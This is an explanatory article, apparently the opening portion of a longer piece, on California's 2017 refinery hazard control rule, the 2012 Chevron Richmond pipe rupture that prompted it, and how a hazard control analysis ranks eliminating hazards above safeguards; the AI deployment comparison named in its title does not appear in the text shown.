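# California's refinery hazard control rule and what a similar duty would require of AI deployers

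## The refinery accidents behind the rule

California's oil refinery safety rule, section 5189.1 of Title 8 of the state's code of regulations, took effect on 1 October 2017. It requires a refinery to look for ways to eliminate a hazard before relying on equipment or procedures that only guard against it. The company must then carry out the recommendations unless it documents an accepted reason for refusing, such as infeasibility. The California Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) enforces the rule. Under earlier process safety law, companies had to study their hazards but were much freer to decide what to do about them, so the newer duty is a possible model for other fields, including organisations that deploy AI systems. California wrote the rule in response to a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, on San Francisco Bay, where staff had spent ten years asking the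 company to inspect or replace the pipe that failed.

Crude oil is a mixture of compounds with different boiling points, which a refinery first separates by heating the oil and feeding it into a tall distillation column. Pipes then carry the separated streams away for further processing. At Richmond, which processed about 250,000 barrels a day, the oil entered the column at roughly 675°F (357°C). Some of the streams that leave such a column are hot enough to catch fire on contact with air. A large unit also takes hours to shut down, so workers cannot quickly stop a bad leak that way.

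Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, as distinct from everyday injuries such as falls. A company with few everyday injuries can still have poor process safety. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people and injured another 180 at BP's refinery in Texas City, where safety efforts had concentrated on injury rates and on getting workers to follow procedures. Seven workers died at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in 2010. Refineries made up about one per cent of the 13,000 or so facilities in the federal Risk Management Program for chemical accidents, yet they had 234 recordable accidents between 2000 and 2010, more than any other industry. These figures come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014). The Board, a federal agency, investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot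 fine companies or write rules for them.

### The Richmond fire

At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012, an operator on a routine round of the Richmond crude unit found a puddle under an insulated pipe. The pipe was part of the 4-sidecut line, which carried light gas oil from the distillation column at about 640°F (338°C), close to the temperature at which that oil ignites by itself. Nobody could isolate the leak from the rest of the process. It was dripping about 40 times a minute, and the supervisors who inspected it thought it was serious but too small to justify a shutdown.

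The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) reconstructs the next two and a half hours. Two inspectors told the group around the leak that corrosion was thinning the line, but that recent measurements showed enough metal to last until 2016. The group therefore suspected a local fault, perhaps from rubbing against a pipe support, that a contractor might be able to clamp. To find it, they had to strip off the insulation. Firefighters pulled at it from the ground with a hooked pole, but gave up when the pipe itself moved. Contractors built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it and began cutting away the metal sheathing. White vapour came out, but they carried on. Oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Crews put out the flames with hoses, which they then used to knock off more of the insulation. Liquid began to spray from the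 pipe, and managers finally decided to shut the unit down.

A hot, opaque cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees, some of whom crawled out by following their hoses. The cloud ignited at 6:33 p.m., about two minutes after the rupture. Eighteen of the employees had already got clear. The other, a firefighter, was in a fire engine about 65 feet from the leak, in an area the incident commander had treated as safe, and he escaped through the flames in his protective clothing. Six employees suffered minor injuries. Residents of Richmond and neighbouring communities had to stay indoors until after 11 p.m. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people sought treatment for complaints such as breathing trouble, chest pain and headaches, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them. The 15,000 includes everyone who sought care, whether or not an injury was confirmed.

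Several people at the scene were uneasy and suggested a shutdown, but they left the decision to the managers present. Nobody used the formal authority to stop unsafe work that Chevron gave every employee. Some firefighters believed the pipe was at about 130°F.

The way the pipe corroded made the inspectors' measurements misleading. In sulfidation corrosion, sulfur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and slowly thin it. Carbon steel with less than 0.10 per cent silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more. The 52-inch piece that burst contained 0.01 per cent, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16 per cent and had thinned far less. Chevron monitored this 8-inch-diameter section of the line at 19 fixed points. Historically, most were on elbows and other fittings, which tend to be high in silicon, and none was on the piece that failed. The U.S. Chemical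 Safety Board calculated in its interim report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), that this piece had lost about 90 per cent of its original wall near the rupture.

Steel with 9 per cent chromium would have avoided the problem. Carbon steel corrodes about nine times faster at these temperatures. The chromium steel's corrosion rate also does not vary with small differences in silicon, so nobody would have needed to search for the weak pieces.

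### Ten years of recommendations

Chevron's central technology company employed specialists who had helped write the industry's guidance on sulfidation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Chevron personnel had recommended at least six times over ten years that the company inspect the line more thoroughly or replace it.

| When | Who made the recommendation | What they recommended | What happened |
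|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An employee who studied corrosion in the unit, and the unit's inspector | More inspection, and an upgrade to 5 per cent chromium steel at the 2007 shutdown | The piece that later failed stayed in service, and nobody inspected it again |
| 2006 | A team of engineers, an inspector and a metallurgist | Monitoring of the entire line with continuous probes | Chevron fitted probes to a stretch that left out the piece that failed |
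| 2007 | The unit's inspector | Replacement of the whole line with 5 per cent chromium steel | Chevron replaced only the part downstream of the pumps |
| 2009 | Chevron's central technology company | A one-time thickness check of every component on high-risk lines | Refinery staff asked for a new pipe instead. Planners refused, and nobody did the check |
| Before the 2011 shutdown | A review group of engineers and planners | An upgrade to 5 per cent chromium steel | Chevron left the pipe in place |
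| 2011 | The unit's inspector and metallurgist | Replacement with 9 per cent chromium steel | Planners refused, citing the existing measurements |

In 2002, an inspector measured the piece of pipe that burst ten years later and found that it had already lost a third of its wall thickness. Managers praised the work as "a save". But Chevron's guidelines treated such extra measurements as notes to be kept outside the main inspection database, which planners relied on.

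Replacing the pipe meant waiting for a turnaround, a planned shutdown of a unit for maintenance and modification. Before each one, Chevron drew up a "Framing Document" listing the criteria a job had to meet. Planners compared the requests with the recorded measurements, which came mainly from the slower-corroding fittings, and concluded that the pipe would last. The criteria also became tighter. In 2007 a repair could qualify if the unit needed it to run for ten years without further work on that equipment, but by 2011 the period was five years. During the 2011 shutdown, crews found part of the adjoining 12-inch pipe so thin that they had to replace it. The planners did not treat this as a warning about the 8-inch pipe, although it was the same age and carried the same oil.

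A request that failed the criteria never reached the refinery's senior managers. Staff could appeal informally to the unit's manager, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that nobody who had asked for the new pipe did so. No senior manager was responsible for making sure the specialists' advice was carried out, and the specialists had no authority over the refinery. In practice, whoever wanted the pipe replaced had to prove that it would fail, using data that did not cover the piece in question. The Board later recommended that Chevron keep an auditable process for every inspection-related job that it refused or postponed, with a way for the person who had requested the job to appeal to higher management.

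### What the law required in 2012

The federal process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992 and applies to workplaces that hold more than specified quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. California runs its own workplace safety programme under federal delegation, so at Richmond Cal/OSHA enforced the state's similar standard, section 5189. Both standards required a process hazard analysis, a team's structured study of what could go wrong in a process and what protects against it. Employers had to resolve the team's recommendations and document how. They also had to review changes to equipment before making them, inspect equipment, and correct anything outside its acceptable limits.

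These duties did not require Chevron to replace the 4-sidecut pipe. Chevron's 2009 hazard analysis of the crude unit did not identify corrosion as a possible cause of a leak, and the company's corrosion specialists took no part in it. The analysis listed general protections, such as good maintenance and extra wall thickness, but neither standard required Chevron to show that they would work or to choose a better metal over more inspection. The analysis team made no recommendation about the pipe, so Chevron had none to resolve. The requests from inspectors and metallurgists went to the turnaround planners instead. The duty to correct deficient equipment did not apply either, because by Chevron's own measurements the pipe was still within its limits.

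The duty to review changes was just as weak. In 2006 Chevron opened such a review in response to the inspector's recommendation, but authorised replacing only the stretch between the pumps and a heat exchanger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board described this part of the standard as "activity-based", meaning that it required a review but a company could comply without fixing the hazard. After the fire Cal/OSHA issued 25 citations and proposed fines of nearly $1 million, but it did not cite Chevron for narrowing the replacement or for failing to evaluate whether its safeguards were effective. Cal/OSHA had made only three planned inspections between 2006 and August 2012, totalling 150 inspector-hours, according to *CSB Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident*, a report in the trade magazine ISHN.

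Richmond also had a stricter local law. Contra Costa County, which surrounds the city, adopted its Industrial Safety Ordinance in 1998 after a run of serious accidents at local plants. County ordinances do not bind the city, so Richmond passed a nearly identical one in 2001 and had county staff do the inspections. Both ordinances required plants to "select and implement inherently safer systems to the greatest extent feasible" and to document their reasons if they found that such a system was not feasible. An inherently safer system changes the process itself instead of adding protection around it.

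Chevron was already under a duty to adopt feasible safer designs when its pipe burst. The Board traced the failure of that duty partly to its wording. The ordinance applied only when a company carried out a hazard analysis or built something new, which left out repairs and rebuilds. It required companies to "consider" safer systems, but not to substantiate a claim that their existing equipment was safe enough. A duty to implement safer designs also depends on the quality of the analysis behind it, and Chevron's analysis was perfunctory. Its team worked through a county checklist in 2009. For the item on corrosion-resistant material, the team answered that its piping had a conservative wall thickness and a suitable allowance for corrosion. The team made three recommendations, all beginning with "consider" and none about the metal of the pipes, and county inspectors accepted the result in 2011.

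### How California wrote the new rule

Governor Jerry Brown set up an Interagency Working Group on Refinery Safety in the autumn of 2012. ISHN's *Refinery safety group calls for tougher regulations* (2013) reported that the group included thirteen agencies and departments and the Governor's office, and took evidence from industry, unions, community groups and emergency services. Its final report, in February 2014, recommended requiring refineries to use inherently safer technology and to look for the root causes of significant incidents, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California's Final Refinery Safety Report Backs Inherently Safer Technologies* (2014). A state task force then took up the work. CalEPA's *Interagency Refinery Task Force* lists a workgroup responsible for revising both Cal/OSHA's regulations and those of the California Accidental Release Prevention program, or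 CalARP. The two refinery rules of 2017 came from this work.

The Chemical Safety Board pressed for a more ambitious rule. In April 2013 it asked the state to require documented use of inherently safer systems to the greatest extent feasible, to reduce the risk of major accidents to "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". Under British safety law, where the phrase originates, a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A May 2014 version of the Board's regulatory report went further and recommended that California adopt a "safety case" system, in which a company must demonstrate to a technically expert regulator that it has met this standard. The version that the Board approved later that year recommended many of the same features within the state's existing type of regulation.

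By then Cal/OSHA had a draft that already contained a review of how equipment deteriorates, an analysis of controls in order of preference, and the phrase "the greatest extent feasible", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014). The rule's main ideas therefore predate the other accident often connected with it. On 18 February 2015 hydrocarbon vapour exploded inside a pollution-control device at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, near Los Angeles. Four workers suffered minor injuries, and a heavy piece of debris landed close to a tank of hydrofluoric acid, which can form a lethal cloud if it escapes. The accident made the rule more urgent and showed that the danger extended beyond one company and beyond the Bay Area, where Contra Costa's ordinance applied.

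The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board adopted the refinery rule in 2017, after the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied its likely cost. A parallel set of requirements, CalARP Program 4, took effect on the same day as the rule. The refinery rule protects workers, and Cal/OSHA enforces it throughout the state. Program 4 protects the public and the environment, and local agencies, such as Contra Costa County's hazardous materials staff, do most of the enforcement. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services oversaw CalARP at state level when Program 4 began, but the California Environmental Protection Agency now does.

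The new rule responded directly to the Richmond fire. Refineries must now review how their equipment can corrode or crack, so hazard analyses should no longer omit a hazard like sulfidation. They must also assess whether their safeguards are effective. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted the rule with reservations. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of May 2018 noted that the state required the new analysis of controls only for major changes and for recommendations from investigations of major incidents, while the Board had wanted it for all changes and all incident investigation recommendations. The Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of July 2021 added that refineries do not have to send their hazard analyses to Cal/OSHA unless it asks for them, and that the rule does not require Cal/OSHA to review them.

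## Eliminating a hazard versus guarding against it

A hazard is a property of a material, or of the conditions in which a company uses it, that can cause harm. In *Inherently Safer Design* (2004), Dennis Hendershot, a chemical engineer at Rohm and Haas, gave the examples of chlorine gas, which is toxic to breathe, and a cylinder of compressed air, which contains a large amount of energy. He pointed out that nobody can eliminate such a property without changing the material or the conditions. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. At Richmond, inspections and extra wall thickness could lower the risk of a fire without making the hot oil any less hazardous.

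### The five levels

The current refinery rule, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* from the California Department of Industrial Relations, ranks five kinds of measure from most to least effective. The top two are inherent safety measures, which change the process itself. The other three are safeguards, which "interrupt the chain of events or mitigate the consequences" after something has started to go wrong.

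| Level | Key words of the definition | Example at a refinery |
|---|---|---|
| First-order inherent safety measure | "eliminates a hazard" | Heating equipment with low-pressure steam instead of a flammable fluid |
| Second-order inherent safety measure | Reduces "the severity of a hazard or the likelihood of a release" with no "add-on safety devices" | Storing ammonia as a solution in water instead of in pure form |
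| Passive safeguard | Works "without the active functioning of any device" | A wall around a storage tank that contains a spill |
| Active safeguard | Serves to "detect and respond to deviations from normal process operations" | A switch that stops a pump when the liquid in a tank gets too high |
| Procedural safeguard | "Policies, operating procedures, training, administrative checks, emergency response" | Permits for welding and other work that produces sparks |

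The three safeguards in the table are examples from the regulation. The steam example comes from a design checklist by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019). The ammonia example comes from Hendershot, who describes a plant where switching from pure ammonia to a 28 per cent solution cut the distance a dangerous cloud would travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten.

The rule requires more at the top of the list than at the bottom. A team that studies a process must recommend ways to eliminate its hazards "to the greatest extent feasible", and then ways to reduce the remaining hazards to the same extent. Recommendations for the three kinds of safeguard only have to "effectively reduce remaining risks". So even a refinery with good safeguards has to do more at the second level if that is feasible. The line between the second and third levels therefore matters, and engineers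 do not always agree on where it lies.

### Kletz and inherent safety

The idea behind the top two levels dates from the 1970s. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people and injured 36. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, gave a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". He questioned whether plants needed to store such large quantities of flammable and toxic material, or to run at such high temperatures and pressures. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, recounts this history in *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), its study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia.

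Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, explained why plants like the one at Flixborough were so dangerous. Only a small part of the raw material reacted on each pass, so the plant had to keep recycling the rest. This made it inefficient and also meant that it held a large stock of hot liquid under pressure, which would turn to vapour and spray if it leaked. Kletz drew a similar lesson from the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where the toxic gas that escaped was an intermediate product that was convenient to store but did not need to be stored. Many companies drastically cut their stocks of such chemicals afterwards.

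The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry group within AIChE, lists four strategies for inherently safer design: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. Kletz used different names for some of them, such as "intensification" for minimising and "attenuation" for moderating, but the ideas are much the same.

Minimising means having less of the hazardous material. Hendershot described a European company that used to store many tons of phosgene, a highly toxic gas, between the process that made it and the process that used it. The company developed equipment that could make phosgene on demand and feed it to the second process without storing it. Substitution replaces a hazardous material or reaction with a less hazardous one. For example, manufacturers of acrylates once used a reaction involving acetylene, carbon monoxide and a toxic nickel compound, but most now start from propylene,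 whose main hazard is fire.

Moderating means using the same material in a safer form or under milder conditions, as with the ammonia solution. Simplifying means removing complications that lead to mistakes. In one of Kletz's examples, two valves were on different floors, so two people had to coordinate to operate them. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding.

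California's definition of inherent safety follows the Center's almost word for word. The hazard reduction must be "permanent and inseparable" from the material or operation, so a company cannot switch it off or neglect it. The rule usually treats substituting a harmless chemical for a toxic one as a first-order measure, and minimising, moderating and simplifying as second-order ones.

Inherently safer designs can also be cheaper, since a smaller stock needs smaller equipment, but Kletz found that companies were slow to adopt them. His main example was Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation and similar jobs. It could halve the cost of distillation equipment, yet very few were in use, even at the company that invented it. Distillation equipment was a small part of a project's cost, and managers did not want to risk delays for a small saving. Companies organised into separate businesses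 might also have no central department able to pay for a trial. If Kletz was right, a company can pass over a safer design even when it would save money, which is one reason to make the search for such designs compulsory.

### Why elimination ranks first

The main argument for the ranking is that added protection can fail. Kletz compared three defences against fire. A water spray is an active safeguard because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Fireproof insulation is passive and needs no trigger, but it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back. If the plant uses a material that does not burn, neither problem arises. Procedural safeguards depend on people doing the right thing under pressure, and they failed at Richmond, where no one used the stop-work authority.

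Inherent safety also limits how bad an accident can be. The National Research Council noted that all the levels can make a worst-case accident less likely, but a smaller or less toxic stock also caps the harm if everything else fails. Emergency services then have a smaller area to plan for, with fewer schools, hospitals and nursing homes that they might have to evacuate.

This is a good argument for considering elimination first, but it does not prove that the higher-ranked measure is always better. Hendershot wrote that the order of reliability holds "usually (but not always)". The National Research Council observed that eliminating a hazard may be prohibitively expensive when a well-designed passive safeguard is affordable. Refineries also cannot make petrol non-flammable, because it has to burn to be useful, so every refinery will need measures from all the levels.

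### Moving risk from one hazard to another

A change that removes one hazard can create or worsen another. Safeguards can do this too. Hendershot cited the first car air bags, which seriously injured or killed some small passengers in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly. But the problem is more awkward for inherent safety measures because the rule gives them priority.

A plant that replaces a large storage tank with a small one has less chemical to leak. AIChE suggests just-in-time deliveries as one way to reduce stocks. But the smaller tank may be unable to take a full rail car, in which case the chemical travels by road. This takes many more trips, because a rail car holds roughly ten times as much as a truck. The National Research Council warned that this could increase the total risk, depending on the route. The plant has detectors and staff who know the chemical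 well, whereas a leak on the road can happen anywhere, and the local responders may know little about the substance.

California's rule is meant to protect employees and covers processes within refineries, including the movement of materials on site. An analysis confined to those limits could count the smaller tank as a clear improvement, even though the extra deliveries move part of the risk to people along the road. This trade-off is sometimes avoidable. In the phosgene example, the company cut its stock by making the chemical as needed, so it did not need extra deliveries.

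Substitutes bring their own hazards. Early refrigerators used ammonia, flammable hydrocarbons or sulphur dioxide. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which are neither flammable nor very toxic. Scientists later discovered that these chemicals damage the environment. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable, but they need as little as 120 grams of it. Hendershot considered this small amount of a hazardous chemical a good solution. He also gave the example of replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with carbon dioxide, which reduces the plant's fire hazard but adds a pressure hazard, because carbon dioxide works as a solvent only at high pressure.

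A chromium steel pipe at Richmond would still have carried the same flammable oil, which could have escaped for some reason other than corrosion. By Hendershot's definition of a hazard, the new steel would not have changed the oil's hazard. The rule's definition of a second-order measure is broader and includes anything that reduces "the likelihood of a release" without an add-on device. Better steel fits that definition, but it also fits part of the definition of a passive safeguard, which covers equipment design features that make a hazard less frequent.

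Engineers have a similar disagreement about reactors strong enough to contain a runaway reaction. According to the National Research Council, some call such a reactor inherently safer, while others call it passive because the high pressure still occurs inside. In ordinary engineering the label may not matter much if the design is sound. Under the California rule, however, a refinery must use inherently safer measures as far as is feasible, while with passive safeguards it must only show that the remaining risk is effectively reduced. The best guide to classification is probably the rule's general definition of a safeguard as something that acts after an "initiating cause". A strong reactor contains a reaction that has already gone wrong, so it is a passive safeguard. Corrosion-resistant steel prevents the failure from starting, so it belongs at the second level.

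### Safer with respect to what?

These cases have led engineers to disagree about what "inherently safer" means. Kletz accepted that no design is completely safe, but he was willing to judge designs as a whole. For example, Higee has more moving parts than the equipment it replaces, but he expected it to improve safety "on balance". Hendershot argued more strictly that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that engineers must evaluate each hazard separately. The Center for Chemical Process Safety agreed, describing inherently safer technologies as "relative" in a 2010 definition for the US Department of Homeland Security. A comparison must specify the alternative, the hazard, the location and the people at risk.

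An overall judgement requires some way to weigh a fire against a toxic release, or harm to workers against harm to neighbours. Researchers have devised many scoring systems for this, but the National Research Council found no consensus on them. Many add different hazards together using weights whose origin is unclear.

The rule largely adopts the relative view. Its definition of inherent safety compares one process with another, and the team must make recommendations "for each process safety hazard" separately. But the rule fixes the ranking of measures. First-order measures count as the most effective "for purposes of this section", so a team cannot rank training above them even if it thinks training would work better in a particular case.

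Two other provisions help with conflicts between hazards. A measure's feasibility depends partly on its effects on health, safety and the environment, so a team has grounds to reject a change that would worsen another hazard. A change that introduces or worsens a process safety hazard also counts as a "major change", and the refinery must do a new analysis of controls before making it. But the rule gives no method for comparing the hazard removed with the hazard added.

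The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, raised this gap in a 2020 petition to the state's Standards Board, asking for guidance on conflicts and an end to the fixed order. In *Petition File No. 584 Board Staff Evaluation*, Nelmida (2021) replied that the team should record the drawbacks of each measure along with its recommendation. A later part of the rule would then let the employer reject or change the recommendation, with written reasons. Without the fixed order, he argued, teams might neglect inherent safety measures altogether. His answer keeps teams looking for ways to eliminate hazards, but it leaves the hardest comparison to the employer after the team has finished.

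In November 2025 the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board proposed a different solution as part of a settlement of two lawsuits by the Association. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explained that teams would consider every hazard a measure might affect and choose the measures they judged most effective against all of them. If they analysed an inherent safety measure but did not recommend it, they would have to explain why in writing. The proposal would have dealt with conflicts more directly, but also given teams more room to choose a safeguard over eliminating a hazard.

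Teams must include in their review measures that other refineries already use or that government agencies recommend. The proposal would also have made this optional. The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, objected in *BGA Comments on WSPA PSM Amendments* (2025) that employers would find it easier to ignore practical safety measures. Two local branches of the United Steelworkers also opposed the changes (Gruenberg, *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans*, 2026). The Board rejected the proposal (Occupational Health & Safety, *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules*, 2026), so the fixed order remains in force.

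## How a hazard control analysis is done

California's refineries apply the ranking of measures through the rule's "hierarchy of hazard controls analysis", or hazard control analysis for short. For each hazard in a process, a team lists the measures that could deal with it, starting with elimination, and writes its recommendations in the same order. Nine of the rule's 24 elements were new in 2017, including this analysis, according to *Cal/OSHA PSM Regulation for Refineries, 2017* (2018), an outline by UCLA LOSH, a workplace safety programme at the University of California, Los Angeles.

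### What triggers an analysis

A refinery must analyse every existing process, even if nothing has gone wrong with it. The text of the rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, lists four other situations that require an analysis.

| Trigger | What the team analyses | When |
|---|---|---|
| An existing process | The whole process, alongside its process hazard analysis | Half of all processes by October 2020 and the rest by October 2022, then at least every five years |
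| A process hazard analysis that identifies a possible major incident | Each recommendation for that scenario | "In a timely manner" |
| An investigation of a major incident | Each recommendation from the investigation | "In a timely manner" |
| A proposed major change | The change | Before the refinery makes it |
| A new process, unit or facility | The design, including the equipment | During design, with recommendations carried out or resolved before start-up |

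A major incident is a fire, explosion or release that could kill or seriously injure someone, whether or not anyone is hurt. Refineries must also investigate near misses, but the recommendations from those investigations do not need a hazard control analysis.

The regular analysis of existing processes is the most important of the five triggers because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. At Richmond, the team that studied the crude unit in 2009 made no recommendation about the corroding pipe, so a duty to analyse only recommendations would not have covered it.

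The most disputed trigger for an analysis is a major change. Major changes include any new process, equipment or highly hazardous material, any operation outside established safe limits, and any alteration that adds or worsens a hazard. Replacing a part with another that meets the same design specifications does not count as a change. A refinery can therefore replace a worn carbon steel pipe with an identical one without an analysis, but a safer pipe made of a better alloy probably counts as new equipment and requires one.

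When the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board proposed amendments, it recorded industry representatives' complaints that the definition covered even trivial changes. Under the amendments, new or altered equipment would have counted only if it took the process outside its safe operating limits, but the Board later rejected them. The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) made a similar change to the parallel analysis in CalARP Program 4, so the two sets of rules now differ. CalEPA's change took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2026).

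The Los Angeles fire department, which enforces CalARP locally, warned that refineries could use the narrower definition to avoid safety reviews. CalEPA replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that it saw no basis for this concern and that a test based on operating limits would be easier to measure and enforce. The test is clearer, but it could miss some increases in danger. For example, an extra tank of flammable liquid at the usual temperature and pressure adds to the hazard but may not breach any limit.

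### Who takes part

The team must have expertise in engineering and in running the process. One member must know the method of analysis, and at least one must be an operating employee who currently works on the process and has experience of it. The requirement for an operating employee is slightly stricter than in a process hazard analysis, where someone who trains the unit's operators is also acceptable. The team consults specialists in process chemistry, control systems, or corrosion and other forms of damage "as necessary".

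The refinery must write a participation plan in consultation with employees and their representatives. The plan must let affected operating and maintenance workers take part in every phase of the analysis. A union may choose which employees join the team. If there is no union, the employer must consult employees on how to select representatives. Employees and their representatives can see all the documents, including trade secrets, although the employer may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anyone who works at the refinery, including contractors' staff, can report a hazard anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports within 30 days.

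The right to participate is only useful if the refinery releases the relevant employees from their normal work. Contra Costa County's health department told CalEPA in 2025 that its audits and inspections had found some refineries pushing employee representatives to attend meetings instead of releasing the employees who operated or maintained the plant. The rule gives some protection, because a representative who does not currently work on the process cannot take the operating employee's place on the team.

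The Western States Petroleum Association, the industry group that sued over the rule, argued that federal law leaves the selection of union participants to collective bargaining. The rejected amendments would have met much of this objection. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025), the participation plan, rather than the union, would have determined how employees were selected. An employer would have provided "effective participation" by giving advance notice of an analysis and considering what participants said. The employer could also have gone ahead if the union failed to name a representative.

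Gruenberg wrote that the settlement behind the amendments would have barred union representatives and other workers from the reviews. The proposed text was less restrictive, but it would have limited representatives to employees at the site. The current definition can include officials from the local or international union. CalMatters' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026) reports that state lawmakers were advancing Senate Bill 966 in August 2026. The bill would write workers' rights to join safety reviews and choose their own representatives into statute, so regulators could not remove them by amending the rule.

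### The steps of the analysis

The team first gathers all the data relevant to risk. Much of it should already exist, because a refinery must keep written records on each process, including what the equipment is made of, how corrosive the materials are, and the safe limits for temperature, pressure and flow. These records also include the results of the damage mechanism review, a separate study of how equipment can corrode, crack or weaken.

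Next, the team identifies the risks from each hazard and ranks them by priority. The rule does not prescribe a scoring method, but the team must describe the one it used.

The team then identifies and analyses "all" inherent safety measures and safeguards for each hazard, from first-order measures down to procedures. It cannot stop at the first option that seems good enough, and it must document every option, including any it later dismisses.

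In the fourth step, the team must search public information for measures that refineries or related industries have "achieved in practice", and for measures that a federal, state or local California agency has required or recommended in a regulation or report. This makes it harder for a team to consider only what its own company usually does. A company will also struggle to argue that a measure is impracticable if a competitor already uses it. But the rule does not define "related industrial sectors", and the search will not find measures that other companies keep confidential.

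Finally, the team writes recommendations for each hazard in the same order, using inherent safety measures as far as feasible before turning to safeguards. Teams often recommend measures at several levels, so a refinery with a safer design may still need alarms and emergency plans.

The amended text of Program 4 also instructs the team to select the measures it judges most effective against all the hazards they affect, an instruction that the Standards Board rejected for the refinery rule. The Los Angeles fire department objected that the instruction weakened the order of preference. CalEPA answered that the text still requires recommendations in priority order. That answer does not settle what a team should do if it judges a safeguard more effective than an inherent safety measure. The difference may not matter much in practice, because refineries must also comply with Cal/OSHA's unamended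 rule.

The team must complete a report within 90 days of developing its recommendations, and the refinery must keep it for the life of the process. The report describes the team, its method, the hazards and the measures it analysed, and gives reasons for the measures it recommends. It does not have to give reasons for rejecting a measure, so a reader might learn that the team considered a better alloy but not why it decided against one.

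### How it differs from a process hazard analysis

In an ordinary process hazard analysis, the team works through possible failures. One common method is the hazard and operability study, in which the team goes through a process section by section and considers deviations such as too much flow or too little pressure. For each deviation, the team notes the possible causes, the possible consequences and the existing safeguards. If the safeguards look adequate, the team can move on without recommending anything.

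The 2017 rule made this judgement more rigorous. For every scenario that could lead to a major incident, the refinery must now do a safeguard protection analysis, which estimates how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Suppose a fault that could overfill a tank occurs once every ten years. An operator responding to an alarm fails to stop the overflow one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. If the two safeguards are independent, the expected frequency of a spill is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. But if both rely on the same level sensor, one broken sensor can disable them together, and the multiplication is wrong. The rule therefore requires the layers of protection to be independent. It also requires the estimates to be based on failure rates from the site or, if the site has none, from the industry.

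In a hazard control analysis, the team must consider whether a tank needs to contain a flammable liquid at all, or so much of it, even if a spill is expected only once in 10,000 years and a company might reasonably accept that risk. If removing or reducing the hazard is feasible, the team must recommend doing so, however good the safeguards are.

This would have mattered at Richmond, where the existing protection looked adequate. Chevron's measurements did not cover the piece of pipe that was corroding fastest, so a calculation based on them would have given a low probability of failure.

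### Applying the steps to the Richmond pipe

Nobody did a hazard control analysis at Richmond before the fire, so any account of one is a reconstruction. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board established the facts about the pipe and Chevron's decisions in its investigation. The risk rankings and recommendations a team would have made are inferred from the text of the rule.

The result depends first on timing. If the rule had taken effect in October 2002, the first analysis would have been due by October 2007. If it had taken effect in October 2007, Chevron could have put off analyzing the crude unit until October 2012, two months after the fire. The reconstruction below assumes a team did the analysis shortly before the 2011 turnaround.

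A damage mechanism review has to cover the inspection history and "all damage mechanism data", so a careful team should have found the 2002 measurement of the weak piece, although it was outside the main inspection database. Even without that measurement, the team would have known that the pipe's corrosion rate could vary greatly and that nobody had checked every piece.

**Risk.** A rupture that released such hot oil could have killed people. Its likelihood was uncertain, but the team would probably have given the pipe a high priority because Chevron's reassuring measurements came mostly from the fittings, which corroded more slowly.

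The team would probably have found no feasible first-order measure, because the flammable oil is part of what the refinery makes and could not be eliminated. For second-order measures, it could have considered steel with 9 per cent chromium, or crude oil with less sulphur. The lower-sulphur crude would have slowed the corrosion, but it would have restricted what the refinery could process and left the weak pieces in place. A thicker carbon steel pipe, which is a passive safeguard, would have delayed failure, though nobody could have said by how much without knowing the silicon content of each piece.

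**Public information.** The team could have started with the industry guidance on corrosion that Chevron's own specialists had helped write. Chevron had replaced another stretch of the same line in 2007, which suggests the work was technically feasible during a turnaround. A team studying a similar pipe today would also have to consider any relevant measures the Chemical Safety Board recommended after the fire.

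**Recommendations.** The table compares four of the options. The last column is a reconstruction.

| Measure | Level | What happened at Richmond | Probable recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with 9 per cent chromium steel | Second-order inherent safety measure | Staff requested it in 2011 and planners refused | Replace all the remaining carbon steel in the line at the 2011 turnaround |
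| Leak detection | Active safeguard | An operator found the leak more than two and a half hours before the pipe burst | Add detectors, together with valves that could isolate the line |
| More inspection | Procedural safeguard | An inspector found the thinning in 2002, but the pipe stayed in service | Check every component at once, and keep checking until the new pipe is in place |
| Emergency procedures | Procedural safeguard | Managers kept the unit running while crews removed insulation near the leak | Shut down before anyone approaches a leak that operators cannot isolate |

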